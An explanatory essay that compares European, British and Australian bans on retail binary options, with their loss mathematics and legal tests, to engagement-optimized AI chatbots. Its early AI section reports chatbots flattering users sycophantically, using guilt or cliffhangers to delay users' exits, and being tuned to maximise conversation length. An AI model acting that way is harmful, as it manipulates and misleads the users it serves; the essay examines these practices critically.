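# What gambling and binary options regulation teaches about engagement-optimized AI products

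## What are binary options and engagement-optimized AI products?

A binary option is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, usually a price move within minutes or hours, and normally nothing if it does not. Firms sold these contracts online to ordinary people across Europe until July 2018, when the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's securities regulator, banned these sales. British authorities have also restricted some gambling machines and online slots.

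Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase the time people spend on it, the messages they send or how often they return. An engagement-optimized AI product is a chatbot or similar system that its maker has tuned this way. The comparison with binary options rests on a suspicion that in both businesses the company earns more when its customer does worse.

### One trade

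ESMA's *Product Intervention Analysis Measure on Binary Options* (2018) gives an example. At 9.30 in the morning a customer pays €100 for an option on a large stock index. If the index is higher at 4pm than at 9.30, the customer receives €180, a profit of €80. Otherwise the customer receives nothing and loses the €100. An index has roughly an even chance of rising over a trading day, so the option the customer bought for €100 is worth about €90 on average.

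The expected return of a bet or trade is its average result over many repetitions, as a share of the stake. Here it is minus 10%. If p is the chance of winning, the expected return is 1.8p − 1, so a customer has to predict the index correctly about 55.6% of the time to break even. Half of all trades still win, which makes the disadvantage hard to notice from experience. It shows up with repetition. After ten trades, the customer needs at least six wins to be ahead, and at even odds the chance of that is about 38%.

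Many brokers pass a customer's order on to somebody else for a fee. Binary option firms were usually the counterparty, meaning they took the other side of the trade themselves, as the German regulator BaFin noted, so a customer's €100 loss was the firm's gain. ESMA believed that many of these firms did not generally hedge by taking out offsetting trades in institutional markets. It estimated that a ban would save customers about as much in total as it cost the firms in revenue. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned consumers that this arrangement put a firm's interests in direct conflict with theirs. The FCA also noted that the bets often lasted between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, and that such short contracts, which resemble fixed-odds betting, could be addictive. The Gambling Commission regulated binary options in Britain until January 2018.

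The contract for difference (CFD) was a related product with a larger market. A CFD pays the change in an asset's price, usually with borrowed exposure. A customer who puts up €100 might hold a €1,000 position, so a 5% fall loses them €50. ESMA restricted CFDs less severely than binary options. It limited the borrowing and made sure that customers could not end up owing money, as Professional Adviser's *ESMA introduces CFD restrictions for sales to retail investors* reported.

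Both measures were product interventions, which ban or restrict a type of product no matter who sells it or how honestly. Regulators ordinarily punish a firm for its misconduct, such as lying in an advertisement or refusing to return a client's money. The FCA's *Product intervention measures for retail binary options* (2019) justified Britain's permanent ban by citing both the inherent risks of the product and the poor conduct of the firms selling it.

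The bans protect retail clients, whom the Dutch regulator AFM (2019) described as non-professional clients and to whom the law gives the most protection. Professional investors may still buy binary options. Regulators used samples of client accounts to show that most retail clients lost money. These samples are account-level data, meaning records of each customer's use, spending and results rather than totals or averages.

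A firm cannot escape the ban by renaming the product. Prediction markets now sell "event contracts", which pay a fixed sum or nothing depending on the answer to a yes-or-no question about the future. In July 2026, ESMA reminded firms in *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options* (2026) that the national bans in force in every member state cover such contracts whenever they count as financial instruments. Coverage depends on whether the contract pays in cash, only at close-out or expiry, and either a predetermined amount or zero.

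### How a casino earns its margin

Casino games and slot machines also return less to players, on average, than they stake. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning £1 bet on a single number returns £36, including the stake. The player gets back an average of 36/37 of a pound, about 97p, and the casino keeps the rest, known as the house edge.

Slot machines are usually described by their return to player, the percentage of stakes that the machine pays out as prizes. A machine with an 85% return keeps 15p of each £1 on average. The Gambling Commission's *Return to player* warns players not to expect that result in any one session, because the average emerges only over a very large number of games, generally 10,000 or more. The percentage applies to every pound staked, including replayed winnings. Someone who brings £20 and replays their winnings for 100 spins at £1 has staked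 £100 and loses £15 on average. The operator therefore earns more on average the longer someone keeps playing.

British operators report their revenue before costs as gross gambling yield. The Gambling Commission's *Regulatory returns guidance* defines this as stakes, plus any other income directly connected with the gambling, minus prizes. A customer who stakes £100 in a month and wins £20 has produced a yield of £80. If the operator then gives back £8 as a loyalty reward, the yield is still £80, because the Commission treats the reward as a cost of doing business. Apart from such adjustments, gross gambling yield equals customers' losses.

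One person can afford a loss that would ruin another, so the amount lost is not itself a measure of harm. British surveys measure harm with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a set of nine questions. The Gambling Commission's survey asks, for example, how often people have gone back to try to recover money they had lost, borrowed or sold something to gamble, or felt guilty about their gambling. Each question has four possible answers, from "never" to "almost always", and the total score falls between 0 and 27. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index* describes 1 to 2 as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk and 8 or more as problem gambling, the point at which a person has suffered adverse consequences and may have lost control. The score is not a diagnosis, and the charity GambleAware (2023) pointed out that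 the index was not developed as a clinical tool and that researchers still argue about how best to use it.

### How companies tune AI products for engagement

Makers of AI products count how many people open the product on a given day, week or month, and they measure retention, the share of new users who still come back some time later. They can also measure how long a session lasts or how many messages it contains.

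One companion company has published exact definitions of its engagement measures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The paper defines conversation length as the average number of user messages per session, and retention as the fraction of users who engaged with the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Retention was the researchers' main goal, but each test of it took a month, so they used a quicker signal from users' behavior. In the simplest version, a chatbot reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back.

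The company drew on a dataset of 50 million partial conversations to train a reward model that predicted which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score. In randomized tests, conversations grew by up to 70% and thirty-day retention rose by more than 30%. The underlying chatbot was small and is now very old, so these figures are a poor guide to the gains available today. The tests do show that a company can train for engagement directly, without human ratings.

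Other digital services use similar shortcuts. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that users of a content-browsing service whose session lasted more than five minutes came back a median of about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions. This was a correlation, and keener users may both stay longer and return sooner. The paper still proposed training on early signs of deep engagement, such as saving an item, to raise later retention.

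Training on approval can push a product in a similar direction without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, in part by adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later. The company thought the ratings, combined with other changes, had probably amplified the sycophancy, and that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made it worse.

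Design affects engagement as much as training does. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a typical companion as a language model combined with a persona, stored memories and human-like cues, such as typing indicators and programmed pauses. The persona gives users a character to return to, memory lets each conversation continue from the last, and notifications prompt them to come back.

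*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) documents how this works in five popular companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Three of them gave users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and three had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character. Two gave users the same currency for turning on notifications. Linky contained slot-machine mini-games. The researchers classified many of the features they saw as dark patterns, interface designs that steer users toward choices that benefit the company at their expense. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a feature was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing, and the walk-throughs covered only a new user's first days.

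Dark patterns can also appear in the chatbot's conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for cliffhangers, unresolved topics that give the user a reason to return, and guilt-inducing remarks about the user's absence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six companion apps and found that 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or a similar tactic to delay the user's exit.

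### Companions, assistants and persuaders

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal relationship. Replika, Character.AI and Talkie are among those built for this purpose, and their companies market them as friends, partners or characters. Legislators have defined companions by what they do rather than what their makers call them, much as ESMA did with event contracts. California's definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across multiple interactions, as Rijo explains. New York's covers systems that remember the user between sessions, raise emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both states exclude customer-service bots.

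General assistants such as ChatGPT are a harder case because their makers built them for tasks, but many people also use them for company. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites an international survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. Some of the features that draw people in are deliberate, such as a warm tone, and others may be by-products of training, a distinction made in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health. The usual worry about such use is emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot that a person finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other parts of life.

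OpenAI does not accept that it is in the engagement business. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also wrote that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence of usefulness. Return visits may be evidence of usefulness, but the data looks the same whether people came back satisfied or could not stay away.

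Other systems are built to persuade. Their operators want to change what a person buys, believes or does, and a single short conversation may be enough. Examples include sales agents that recommend their owners' products and campaign chatbots. The categories overlap. A companion that talks a user into buying a virtual gift is also selling, and an assistant that carries advertising might start to persuade users if advertisers could influence its answers.

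### How AI products earn money

Most AI products combine several of these sources of income:

- With a flat subscription, the user pays the same amount each month however much they use the product; Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99.
- With in-app currency, the user buys credits and spends them on extras, as in the consumer apps of MiniMax, the developer of Talkie.
- With advertising, other businesses pay to reach the user, and OpenAI has tested this in the cheaper tiers of ChatGPT.
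- With usage fees, the customer, often another company building on the model, pays for the amount of text the model processes.

A company may earn revenue in all four ways at once. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), listed subscriptions, a free tier supported by advertising and commerce, and usage-based pricing, and reported record numbers of daily and weekly users.

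None of these arrangements makes the user's loss the company's gain, as a binary option does. Character.AI charges a subscriber $9.99 a month whether the product helps or harms them. If profit and harm go together here, the connection has to run through behavior, with dependence leading to heavier use, which leads to more purchases, more advertising or a subscription that the user cannot bring themselves to cancel. To trace that connection, a regulator would need account-level data that pairs each person's use and spending with some measure of harm, as researchers can do for gamblers with the PGSI. The companies hold the records of use and spending. Regulators acted against binary options when they could tie the firms' profits to their customers' losses. It is unclear whether such a tie exists in AI products, or whether anyone could show it.

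## How did regulators prove that binary options lose customers money?

ESMA published its evidence on 1 June 2018, a month before its ban took effect. It showed mathematically that anyone who keeps buying binary options should expect to lose money, and used the selling firms' records to show that most customers had. It needed both kinds of evidence because the mathematics applies equally to roulette, and a year of poor results could have been bad luck.

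### The formula

ESMA scaled every trade to a stake of 100. Let p be the chance of winning and b the amount a winner receives, including the returned stake. The expected return r is then

r = pb/100 − 1

ESMA's index option has a 50% chance of paying €180 on a €100 stake, so r, the expected return per trade, is −10%. The expected loss is proportional to the number of trades. It is €200 after 20 trades of €100 and €1,000 after 100.

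ESMA used the binomial distribution to find how many customers end up ahead, since an average does not show this. The distribution gives the probability of each possible number of wins in a run of independent trades. If each trade has a 50% chance of winning, the probability of exactly k wins in n trades is C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k wins among n trades.

Suppose a customer makes 20 trades of €100, each with a 50% chance of winning €80 and a 50% chance of losing the €100. Eleven wins bring in €880 and nine losses cost €900, so the customer loses €20 despite winning more than half the trades. Twelve wins leave a profit of €160. The chance of winning at least 12 trades is about 25%, so about 75% of such customers would lose money.

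The same calculation works for any number of trades. After 100 trades, 55 wins bring in €4,400 against €4,500 of losses, so a customer needs at least 56 wins to make a profit. About 14% of customers would manage that, and the other 86% or so would lose money.

| Trades of €100 | Wins needed to be ahead | Customers behind | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | €10 |
| 20 | 12 | 75% | €200 |
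| 100 | 56 | 86% | €1,000 |
| 150 | 84 | 92% | €1,500 |
| 250 | 139 | 96% | €2,500 |

ESMA worked through the 20-trade case in full. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) later repeated the simulation, and its *Regulation Impact Statement* (2021) gives the 92% figure for 150 trades. The other rows follow from the formula.

The share of customers who are behind rises and falls over the first few trades. After two trades it is 75%, because one win and one loss leave a customer €20 down. After three it is back to 50%, because two wins and a loss make a profit. Someone who tries the product a few times therefore has a fair chance of coming away ahead.

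ESMA also calculated how likely a customer was to run out of money. A customer with €1,000 who places 20 trades of €100 loses it all if five or fewer win, and the chance of that is just over 2%. The true figure is higher because the calculation assumes that the customer makes all 20 trades. It leaves out people who lose their first ten and would have recovered if they had been able to keep trading.

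### Winning most trades and still losing

ESMA based its example with the steep 10% disadvantage on prices from firms' public websites, and it called the exact numbers illustrative. It also tested a much more generous contract, based on a large firm's quoted prices, which won 87.85% of the time and paid 111.7 on a winning stake of 100. Customers would still lose about 1.9% of their stake on average (0.8785 × 111.7/100 − 1 ≈ −0.019).

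A customer who buys this contract wins about seven trades in eight. Each win earns €11.70 and each loss costs €100, so one loss cancels the profit from more than eight wins. To break even, the customer must win about 89.5% of trades, which means 90 wins in 100 trades. By the binomial formula, about 68% of customers fall short. A customer who judged the contract by how often it paid out would think it was very good.

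Firms also sold "touch" options, which pay if the price reaches a set level at any moment before expiry, and options that pay if the price finishes within a range. The same formula applies with different values of p and b, because each contract still pays a fixed sum with some probability. ESMA pointed out that p is harder for customers to judge in these variants. The value of a touch option depends on the whole path of the price, not only on where it ends.

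Some firms also let customers sell an option back before it expired. In ESMA's example, an option costs €100, pays €190 if it wins and lasts three hours. After an hour, the price has moved against the customer and the chance of winning has dropped to 25%, so the option is worth 25% of €190, or €47.50. The firm offers €45 to buy it back and charges €50 for another one. A customer who sells early is less likely to lose the whole stake, but receives €2.50 less than the option is worth, which lowers the expected return.

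ESMA also checked the assumption that a simple up-or-down bet has even odds. Using the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a standard method of pricing options, it found that 50% was a good approximation across the range of interest rates, price volatility and contract lengths that customers might plausibly meet.

### Why more trades make it worse

ESMA proved that if the expected return per trade, r, is negative, the chance that a customer is ahead tends to zero as the number of trades grows. This holds whatever the price of the options.

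The proof uses the weak law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent results settles close to the expected value. If Sₙ is the customer's average return per trade after n trades, the chance that Sₙ differs from r by more than any fixed margin tends to zero as n grows. In the example with r = −10%, a margin of half the size of r is 5 percentage points, so the chance that the average return is above −5% tends to zero. A customer who is ahead has an average return above zero, so the chance of being ahead also tends to zero.

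Losses eventually exceed any fixed sum. Suppose a customer has €5,000, enough for 50 stakes of €100. To have lost less than that after n trades, the customer's average return per trade must be better than −50/n. Beyond 1,000 trades, the average must be better than −5%, and the chance of that falls toward zero as trading continues. Anyone with a limited budget who keeps trading should expect to lose all of it.

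The argument assumes that the trades are independent of each other and that r is negative. ESMA defended the second assumption by arguing that firms could not survive if they sold contracts that made money for customers on average. This is a good argument about customers as a group, but a person who can predict the next five minutes better than the firm could still have a positive r. BaFin's *General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2019) explains why such people were likely to be rare. Firms had real-time prices and far more experience in valuing the contracts, and a customer had to beat their odds repeatedly by enough to cover the fees.

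The theorem also doesn't show how quickly customers fall behind. After 100 trades, 86% of customers are behind if their disadvantage is 10%, compared with 68% if it is 1.9%. If most customers had stopped after three trades, the theorem would have been true but almost irrelevant. ESMA needed to know how much customers traded and how much they had won or lost.

### What the firms' records showed

National regulators had collected results from three firms, at least two of them large. ESMA published the figures without the firms' names.

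| Firm and period | Trades won | Accounts that lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, July 2015 to December 2016 | 54% | 83% |
| Firm B, up-or-down options, 2016 | 50.7% | 83.3% |
| Firm B, "volatility" options, 2016 | 44.9% | 73.7% |
| Firm C, June 2015 to March 2017 | 49% before fees | 85% |

Firm A's clients won more than half of their trades, but 83% of accounts lost money because the average win was smaller than the average loss. The firm's own documents implied that an option was worth, on average, 83% of what the customer paid for it, an expected return of −17%. If 54% of trades won, the average winning trade must have paid out about €154 on a €100 stake (0.54 × 154 ≈ 83), a profit of €54 compared with a loss of €100 on each losing trade. Firm A added that it might make the terms worse later, because it had been trying to win market share since launch.

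Customers traded a lot. Figures from one of the three firms imply that its clients averaged between 100 and 200 trades each in 2016. Two other firms reported monthly averages for the summer of 2017 of 27 to 33 transactions per account at one and 44 to 54 at the other. At that last rate, an average customer would pass 100 trades in about two months.

By the formula, a 10% disadvantage leaves 86% of customers behind after 100 trades and about 95% after 200. For most products, the firms reported that 83% to 85% of customers lost money. These figures are slightly lower, as expected if a minority of very heavy traders raised the average number of trades and many customers stopped early. ESMA concluded that the data agreed closely with its model. One result from Firm B fit less well. Its clients lost individual trades more often on volatility options than on up-or-down options, but fewer accounts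 lost money overall on volatility options. ESMA suggested that customers may have traded volatility options less often, but the firm had not disclosed enough about the product to confirm this.

The firms supplied and certified all of these figures themselves. Nobody audited them, and ESMA disclaimed responsibility for their accuracy. Firms that feared a ban had a reason to make customers' results look better than they were, so any deliberate errors probably understated customers' losses. That is a guess about motive, though, and checking a sample of accounts against bank records would have been better.

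Other countries' figures were similar. BaFin's order lists the loss rates that national regulators had reported to ESMA:

- In Cyprus, where many of the firms held their licenses, 87% of sampled accounts at ten firms lost money between January and August 2017, with an average loss of about €480.
- In Poland, one investment firm's data showed that 86.3% of clients lost in 2016 and 86.4% in 2017.
- In Italy, up to 74% of clients lost in 2016, and the average loss was about €590.
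- In Britain, between 81% and 85% of accounts lost in 2016, with average losses between £400 and £1,200.

In the British figures, clients seemed to have made a profit on their trades but lost money once the firms deducted transaction fees. The FCA took this as a sign that clients may not have understood how the fees affected their returns. The agreement between countries is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because these figures also came from firms' reports or samples of their accounts.

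### Australia's longer record

Australia banned binary options for retail clients in May 2021, nearly three years after ESMA did, so ASIC had more time to gather evidence. It could also test the model's central prediction, that more customers lose money when they trade more.

One provider analyzed its Australian clients over the year to 30 November 2019 and found that 67% lost money in an average week, 74% over an average three-month period and 78% over the full year. Only 2.7% made a profit of A$500 or more across the year. ASIC's *Public notice* (2021) reports the same pattern in trades from 2018, where the share of clients losing on fifty-fifty options rose with the number of trades they made. This steady rise is better evidence than a single annual loss rate, because a run of bad luck would not produce it.

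In 2018 Australia's five licensed binary options providers entered into about 140 million transactions with retail clients and took A$490 million in gross trading revenue, or about A$3.50 a transaction. At one provider the average contract lasted less than six minutes. Most of the clients lived abroad. After ASIC warned firms in April 2019 that they might be breaking other countries' laws, the number of retail clients fell from more than 280,000 to under 12,000, nearly all of them Australian residents.

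Losses therefore shrank well before the ban, but loss rates hardly changed. Nine providers had told ASIC in 2017 that about 80% of their clients lost money over a year. The other speculative products that ASIC reviewed at the time had lower loss rates, of up to 72% for CFDs and 63% for currency trading with borrowed money (Patron, 2018, *ASIC calls on OTC derivatives sector to improve practices*).

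The clearest Australian figures come from five licensed issuers and cover the 13 months before the ban. ASIC (2022) found that between 74% and 77% of active retail clients lost money in that time. Losing accounts lost A$15.7 million and winning accounts made A$1.7 million, for a combined net loss of A$14 million.

These sums are more informative than the share of losing accounts, which counts someone who lost A$5 the same as someone who lost A$50,000. Individual losses in and around 2019 ranged from less than A$500 to more than A$100,000, according to confidential submissions to ASIC.

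### Counting firms' revenue as customers' losses

The *Regulator Assessment* (2019) from Britain's FCA estimated that a permanent ban on binary options would cost the four firms that had issued them before ESMA's ban about £17 million a year in revenue. It counted the same £17 million as the benefit to customers, on the grounds that any profit the firms gave up was a loss that customers avoided.

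The customers' loss and the firms' revenue match because they are the same total. The FCA added up the net profits and losses that firms reported for their retail accounts. Since the firm is the counterparty to its customers' trades, it gains what they lose. ESMA had estimated that British providers had about 40,000 clients. As a rough check, dividing £17 million among them gives an average loss of about £425, near the bottom of the range of average losses that the FCA had found for 2016.

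ASIC used the providers' A$490 million of revenue as an estimate of what clients had lost, noting that the revenue combined trading losses with spreads, fees and commissions. ESMA also equated client losses with provider revenue when it estimated the size of the European market. It assumed at most 500,000 accounts, each losing about €500 a year, which gives an upper limit of €250 million for the industry's annual net revenue.

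The FCA's sum counts firms' lost revenue as a gain for customers, which works only if customers got nothing of value from the trades apart from the payouts. The FCA held that binary options were of little use for managing risk and were unlikely to make money over time. The same sum would make no sense for most products. If regulators banned kettles, shops would lose revenue, but customers would have to go without kettles.

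The remaining possibility is that customers traded for enjoyment, as people pay for a night at a casino knowing that they will probably lose. ASIC looked for evidence of this in its consultation, but none of the 44 individuals who commented specifically on binary options supported the idea that people traded for recreation. Eleven opposed the ban, and six of those said that they were informed traders pursuing a profit. These few people chose to write in, so their comments are weak evidence about other clients. ASIC also acknowledged that it had no data on how many clients understood the likely losses and accepted them. ESMA had inferred from the loss rates that customers as a group overestimated their returns. That inference is reasonable for a product sold as an investment, but nobody had measured what customers expected.

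A more practical problem is that some customers might move to sellers outside British and European rules. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviewed the estimate, validated the FCA's figure and praised its use of firms' data, but criticized the assessment for not discussing this possibility. If someone who would have lost £425 at a licensed firm loses it at an unlicensed one instead, the ban costs the licensed firm £425 without saving the customer any money.

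Even without displacement, the ban's £17 million benefit and £17 million cost cancel out. The official summary listed the ban only as a cost of £128.8 million over ten years, because that figure counted the effect on businesses. The case for acting therefore had to rest on who bore the losses. ESMA argued that a loss hurts more when the customer did not expect it, and that the same total may do more damage when it falls on fewer people.

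### The fraud around the product

There was also a good deal of outright fraud alongside the licensed trade. The loss rates and totals above come from licensed firms, which had regulators to report to, and leave out money that people sent to unlicensed sellers.

If a website takes a deposit and never returns it, the chance of winning and the size of the payout are irrelevant, and a regulator can pursue the seller without proving that the product is bad. For example, ASIC permanently banned two people from financial services after courts convicted them of running a binary options "boiler room", a high-pressure telephone sales operation. It also published a warning about a website called Titantrade.com and searched app stores for binary options apps that unlicensed businesses were offering to Australians.

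Licensed firms were not always honest either. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Warns Retail Investors of Cyprus-Based Forex and Binary Options Brokers* reported that the Cyprus regulator had fined or settled with eight firms it supervised. BaFin described a subtler abuse that other regulators had found, in which firms adjusted the price at expiry unevenly to turn winning options into losing ones. A firm has an incentive to do this when it bets against its own customer and sets the closing price. It could also gain by moving the expiry time by a few milliseconds. Customers of licensed firms complained about such manipulation and about difficulty withdrawing their money.

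Judging by the win rates, the product probably caused the losses, not cheating. An honest up-or-down option should win about half the time. Firm B's clients won 50.7% of their up-or-down options, and Firm C's clients won 49% of all their trades before fees. If the firms had been turning many winners into losers, these rates should have been clearly lower. This evidence is not conclusive because the firms reported the win rates themselves. But even without any dishonesty, a 10% disadvantage over 100 or more trades is enough to produce losses on the scale they reported.

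When the FCA made its ban permanent, it wrote that the pricing structure of binary options "ensures that most retail clients lose money". For that reason, it rejected a suggestion to license a set of approved brokers. Even if an approved broker had paid out every win on time, most of its customers would still have lost money.

The ban made fraud easier to recognize. LeapRate's *The permanent ban on the sale of binary options to retail consumers* quoted Christopher Woolard, an FCA director, who called binary options "gambling products dressed up as financial instruments". He warned that any firm still selling them to ordinary customers was likely to be a scam, because such sales were now illegal.

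## What did the law require before a product could be banned?

To ban binary options, European regulators had to show that customers' losses were a serious investor protection problem, that existing rules could not deal with it, and that a ban would not do disproportionate harm. Australia's regulator had a shorter test to meet. Proof that most customers lost money was not enough by itself for a regulator to ban the product. People who insure their homes also lose money on average, and that is not a reason to ban home insurance.

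### The European conditions

*Regulation (EU) No 600/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), or MiFIR, provides the power to ban a financial product across the EU. It began to apply on 3 January 2018. Article 40 gives ESMA a temporary power, and Article 42 gives national regulators a lasting one. Both cover the marketing, distribution and sale of financial instruments, and neither requires misconduct by a firm.

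Under Article 40, ESMA has to establish that:

- the measure addresses a significant investor protection concern, or a threat to markets or financial stability;
- existing EU rules do not address the problem;
- national regulators have not acted, or have not done enough;
- any damage to investors or to the efficiency of markets is not disproportionate to the benefits;
- the measure does not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms shift their business to escape the rules.

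An Article 40 measure expires after three months unless ESMA renews it. ESMA renewed the binary options ban three times, which gave national regulators until July 2019 to adopt their own. The condition about national regulators was easy to meet because, although Belgium and France had already restricted the marketing or advertising of these products, *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) found that no national regulator had yet used Article 42 against them.

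Article 42 also starts from a significant investor protection concern, but it is stricter about alternatives. A national regulator must have reasonable grounds to believe that existing rules are insufficient and that better supervision or enforcement of them would not address the concern better. The measure must be proportionate, given the risks, the sophistication of the investors and the effect on people who benefit from the product. Except in urgent cases, the regulator must give other regulators and ESMA a month's notice, with its evidence. ESMA then publishes an opinion, and a regulator that goes against it must publicly explain why. A national ban has no expiry date, but the regulator must revoke it if the conditions no longer hold.

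The law sets no loss rate at which an investor protection concern becomes "significant". A separate EU regulation lists 22 groups of factors, including the product's complexity, the probability and scale of losses, the clients' education and wealth, the gap between expected return and risk, and the selling methods. Regulators must assess the relevance of all of them, but one can be enough to establish a concern. The French regulator, the AMF, singled out eight when it banned binary options. The law therefore leaves much to judgment, and even a regulator with good loss data has to argue its case.

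### Australia's test

Australia's test is in section 1023D of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001). ASIC may ban or restrict a financial product if it is satisfied that the product is, or is likely to be, available to retail clients and has caused, will cause or is likely to cause them significant detriment. ASIC must consider the nature and extent of the detriment, the actual or potential financial loss, and the impact on clients. Financial loss is only one of these factors, so detriment can presumably take other forms.

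Unlike Article 42, this test does not separately require that existing rules have failed. According to ASIC's *Product intervention power* (2020), the regulator can act against a product even if its seller has met every disclosure and design duty. But it must consult before making an order and publish its reasons for thinking the order is an appropriate way to reduce the detriment.

The guide also describes limits on the power. ASIC does not intend it to prevent all losses or remove risk from financial markets. ASIC also will not use it to approve products in advance, because buyers might then assume that any product it had not acted against was safe. An order applies only to future sales, and the statute confines it to conduct toward retail clients.

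ASIC's *Public notice—Product intervention order in relation to binary options* (2021) relied mainly on the share of losing accounts, the sums lost and the features of the contracts. More than 60 submissions to ASIC's consultation discussed the proposed ban. Four binary options providers, one of which had since stopped selling them, supported the ban, as did 33 of the 44 individuals who commented. None of those 33 offered evidence that binary options had harmed them personally, but ASIC could meet the legal test without such evidence because it had the account records.

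### The argument against binary options

ESMA adopted its ban in Decision (EU) 2018/795 on 22 May 2018, the same day as its restrictions on CFDs, as a notice from ESMA (2018) records. The Dutch regulator endorsed the reasoning of that decision when it made its own ban. AFM's *Prohibition of Binary Options* (2019) restates much of it and applies it to each condition of Article 42. Combined with ESMA's analysis of the alternatives, the argument has six premises:

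1. Most retail accounts lose money.
2. The pricing of the contracts causes the losses.
3. The firm is usually the counterparty, so it gains what its customers lose.
4. The product has no other benefit that makes up for the expected loss.
5. Repeated trading makes the loss larger and more likely.
6. Limits on stakes or duration would leave the cause of the loss in place.

If all six are true, a ban on sales to retail clients is the mildest measure that deals with the problem.

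The AFM collected figures from firms in 2017 and 2018 and found that 87% of Dutch retail clients had lost money, in line with the figures from other countries. But a high loss rate is not always objectionable, since people may sensibly accept a large chance of losing for a small chance of a big gain. ESMA likewise said that risk alone is not necessarily harmful if investors can reasonably expect higher returns in exchange.

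ESMA had used a formula to show that pricing causes customers to lose on average, whichever contract they choose. Without this premise, a firm could have blamed the losses on its customers' poor judgment.

A binary options firm that takes the other side of its customers' trades gains what they lose. This conflict of interest matters because it gives the firm little reason to improve the product and good reason to encourage more trading. The customers' loss does not depend on who takes the other side, since they would do just as badly if a broker sold them somebody else's overpriced options for a flat fee.

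**Binary options offer no benefit that makes up for the expected loss.** ESMA compared them with insurance, which also has a negative expected return. Suppose a homeowner pays €300 a year to insure against a one-in-1,000 chance of a €200,000 fire. The policy pays out €200 a year on average, so its expected return is minus 33%, compared with minus 10% in ESMA's example of a binary option. The policy may still be a sensible purchase, because it pays out when the owner has lost a house.

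A binary option is much less useful for hedging than an ordinary option because its payment is fixed. An investor who owns €10,000 of shares loses €100 if they fall by 1% and €2,000 if they fall by 20%, but a binary option that pays €180 when the shares fall would pay €180 either way. An ordinary option to sell at a set price pays more the further the shares fall. Some trade organizations told ESMA that certain binary options could still serve as a hedge, or replace an order to sell automatically at a set price. They may have been right about some contracts, but a retail investor seems unlikely to need a hedge that lasts five minutes.

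Customers who trade more are more likely to have lost money overall, and firms offered them bonuses to trade more. The French regulator reported that customers typically had to invest 20 or 30 times the value of a bonus before they could withdraw it. A customer with a €100 bonus would have to place at least €2,000 of trades and, at an expected return of minus 10%, should expect to lose €200 on them. BaFin noted that trading features such as "doubling" made the product similar to gambling. It also reported that Britain's FCA had seen some investors place many bets within days or weeks while losing money overall.

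### Why regulators did not rely on existing rules

Binary options firms already had to follow many rules. The AFM examined four sets of them and concluded that better enforcement would not solve the problem.

Firms had to give clients clear and accurate information about risks and costs. The AFM argued that information does not change the expected return, and that the contracts would be hard to understand even if firms described them correctly. Firms also had to check whether a complex product was appropriate for a client, but a client who failed the check got only a warning and could still trade. The stricter suitability rules applied to investment advice and portfolio management, and most people bought binary options on a website without either. Firms also had to get clients the best available result when carrying out their orders, but this did not change the product itself.

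Product governance rules require firms to identify a group of customers whose needs a product meets and to sell it to them. The AFM could not identify any group of retail clients for whom binary options were suitable. Strictly enforcing this duty would therefore have had much the same effect as a ban, but more slowly, because the regulator would have had to pursue each firm separately and start again whenever a firm launched a new version. The AFM argued that this would place a disproportionate burden on regulators and firms.

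The Dutch case is weakest in showing that existing rules were inadequate. Firms had sold binary options to Dutch customers despite the product governance rules, but that could reflect poor enforcement as easily as poor rules. However, the AFM had also tried milder measures, warning the public about binary options in 2013 and announcing an advertising ban in 2017, and clients had continued to lose money.

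### Why a retail ban and not something milder or stricter

ESMA considered three measures: a ban on sales to retail clients, limits on binary options for retail clients, and a ban on sales to everyone.

The limits might have capped the money a customer could invest or set a minimum duration for each contract. ESMA acknowledged that they would aim to reduce the risk of substantial harm, but objected that customers would still face a negative expected return with no compensating benefit. Both points are correct. With an expected return of minus 10%, 100 trades of €100 lose €1,000 on average and 100 trades of €20 lose €200, so a €20 cap on stakes would have prevented most of the loss.

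ESMA's preference for a ban depends on the premise that the product has no benefit. A cap lets customers keep any benefit while limiting their losses, but if there is no benefit, it only leaves them with a smaller loss. Limits would also have taken regulators more work, because they would have had to check each firm's contracts in detail.

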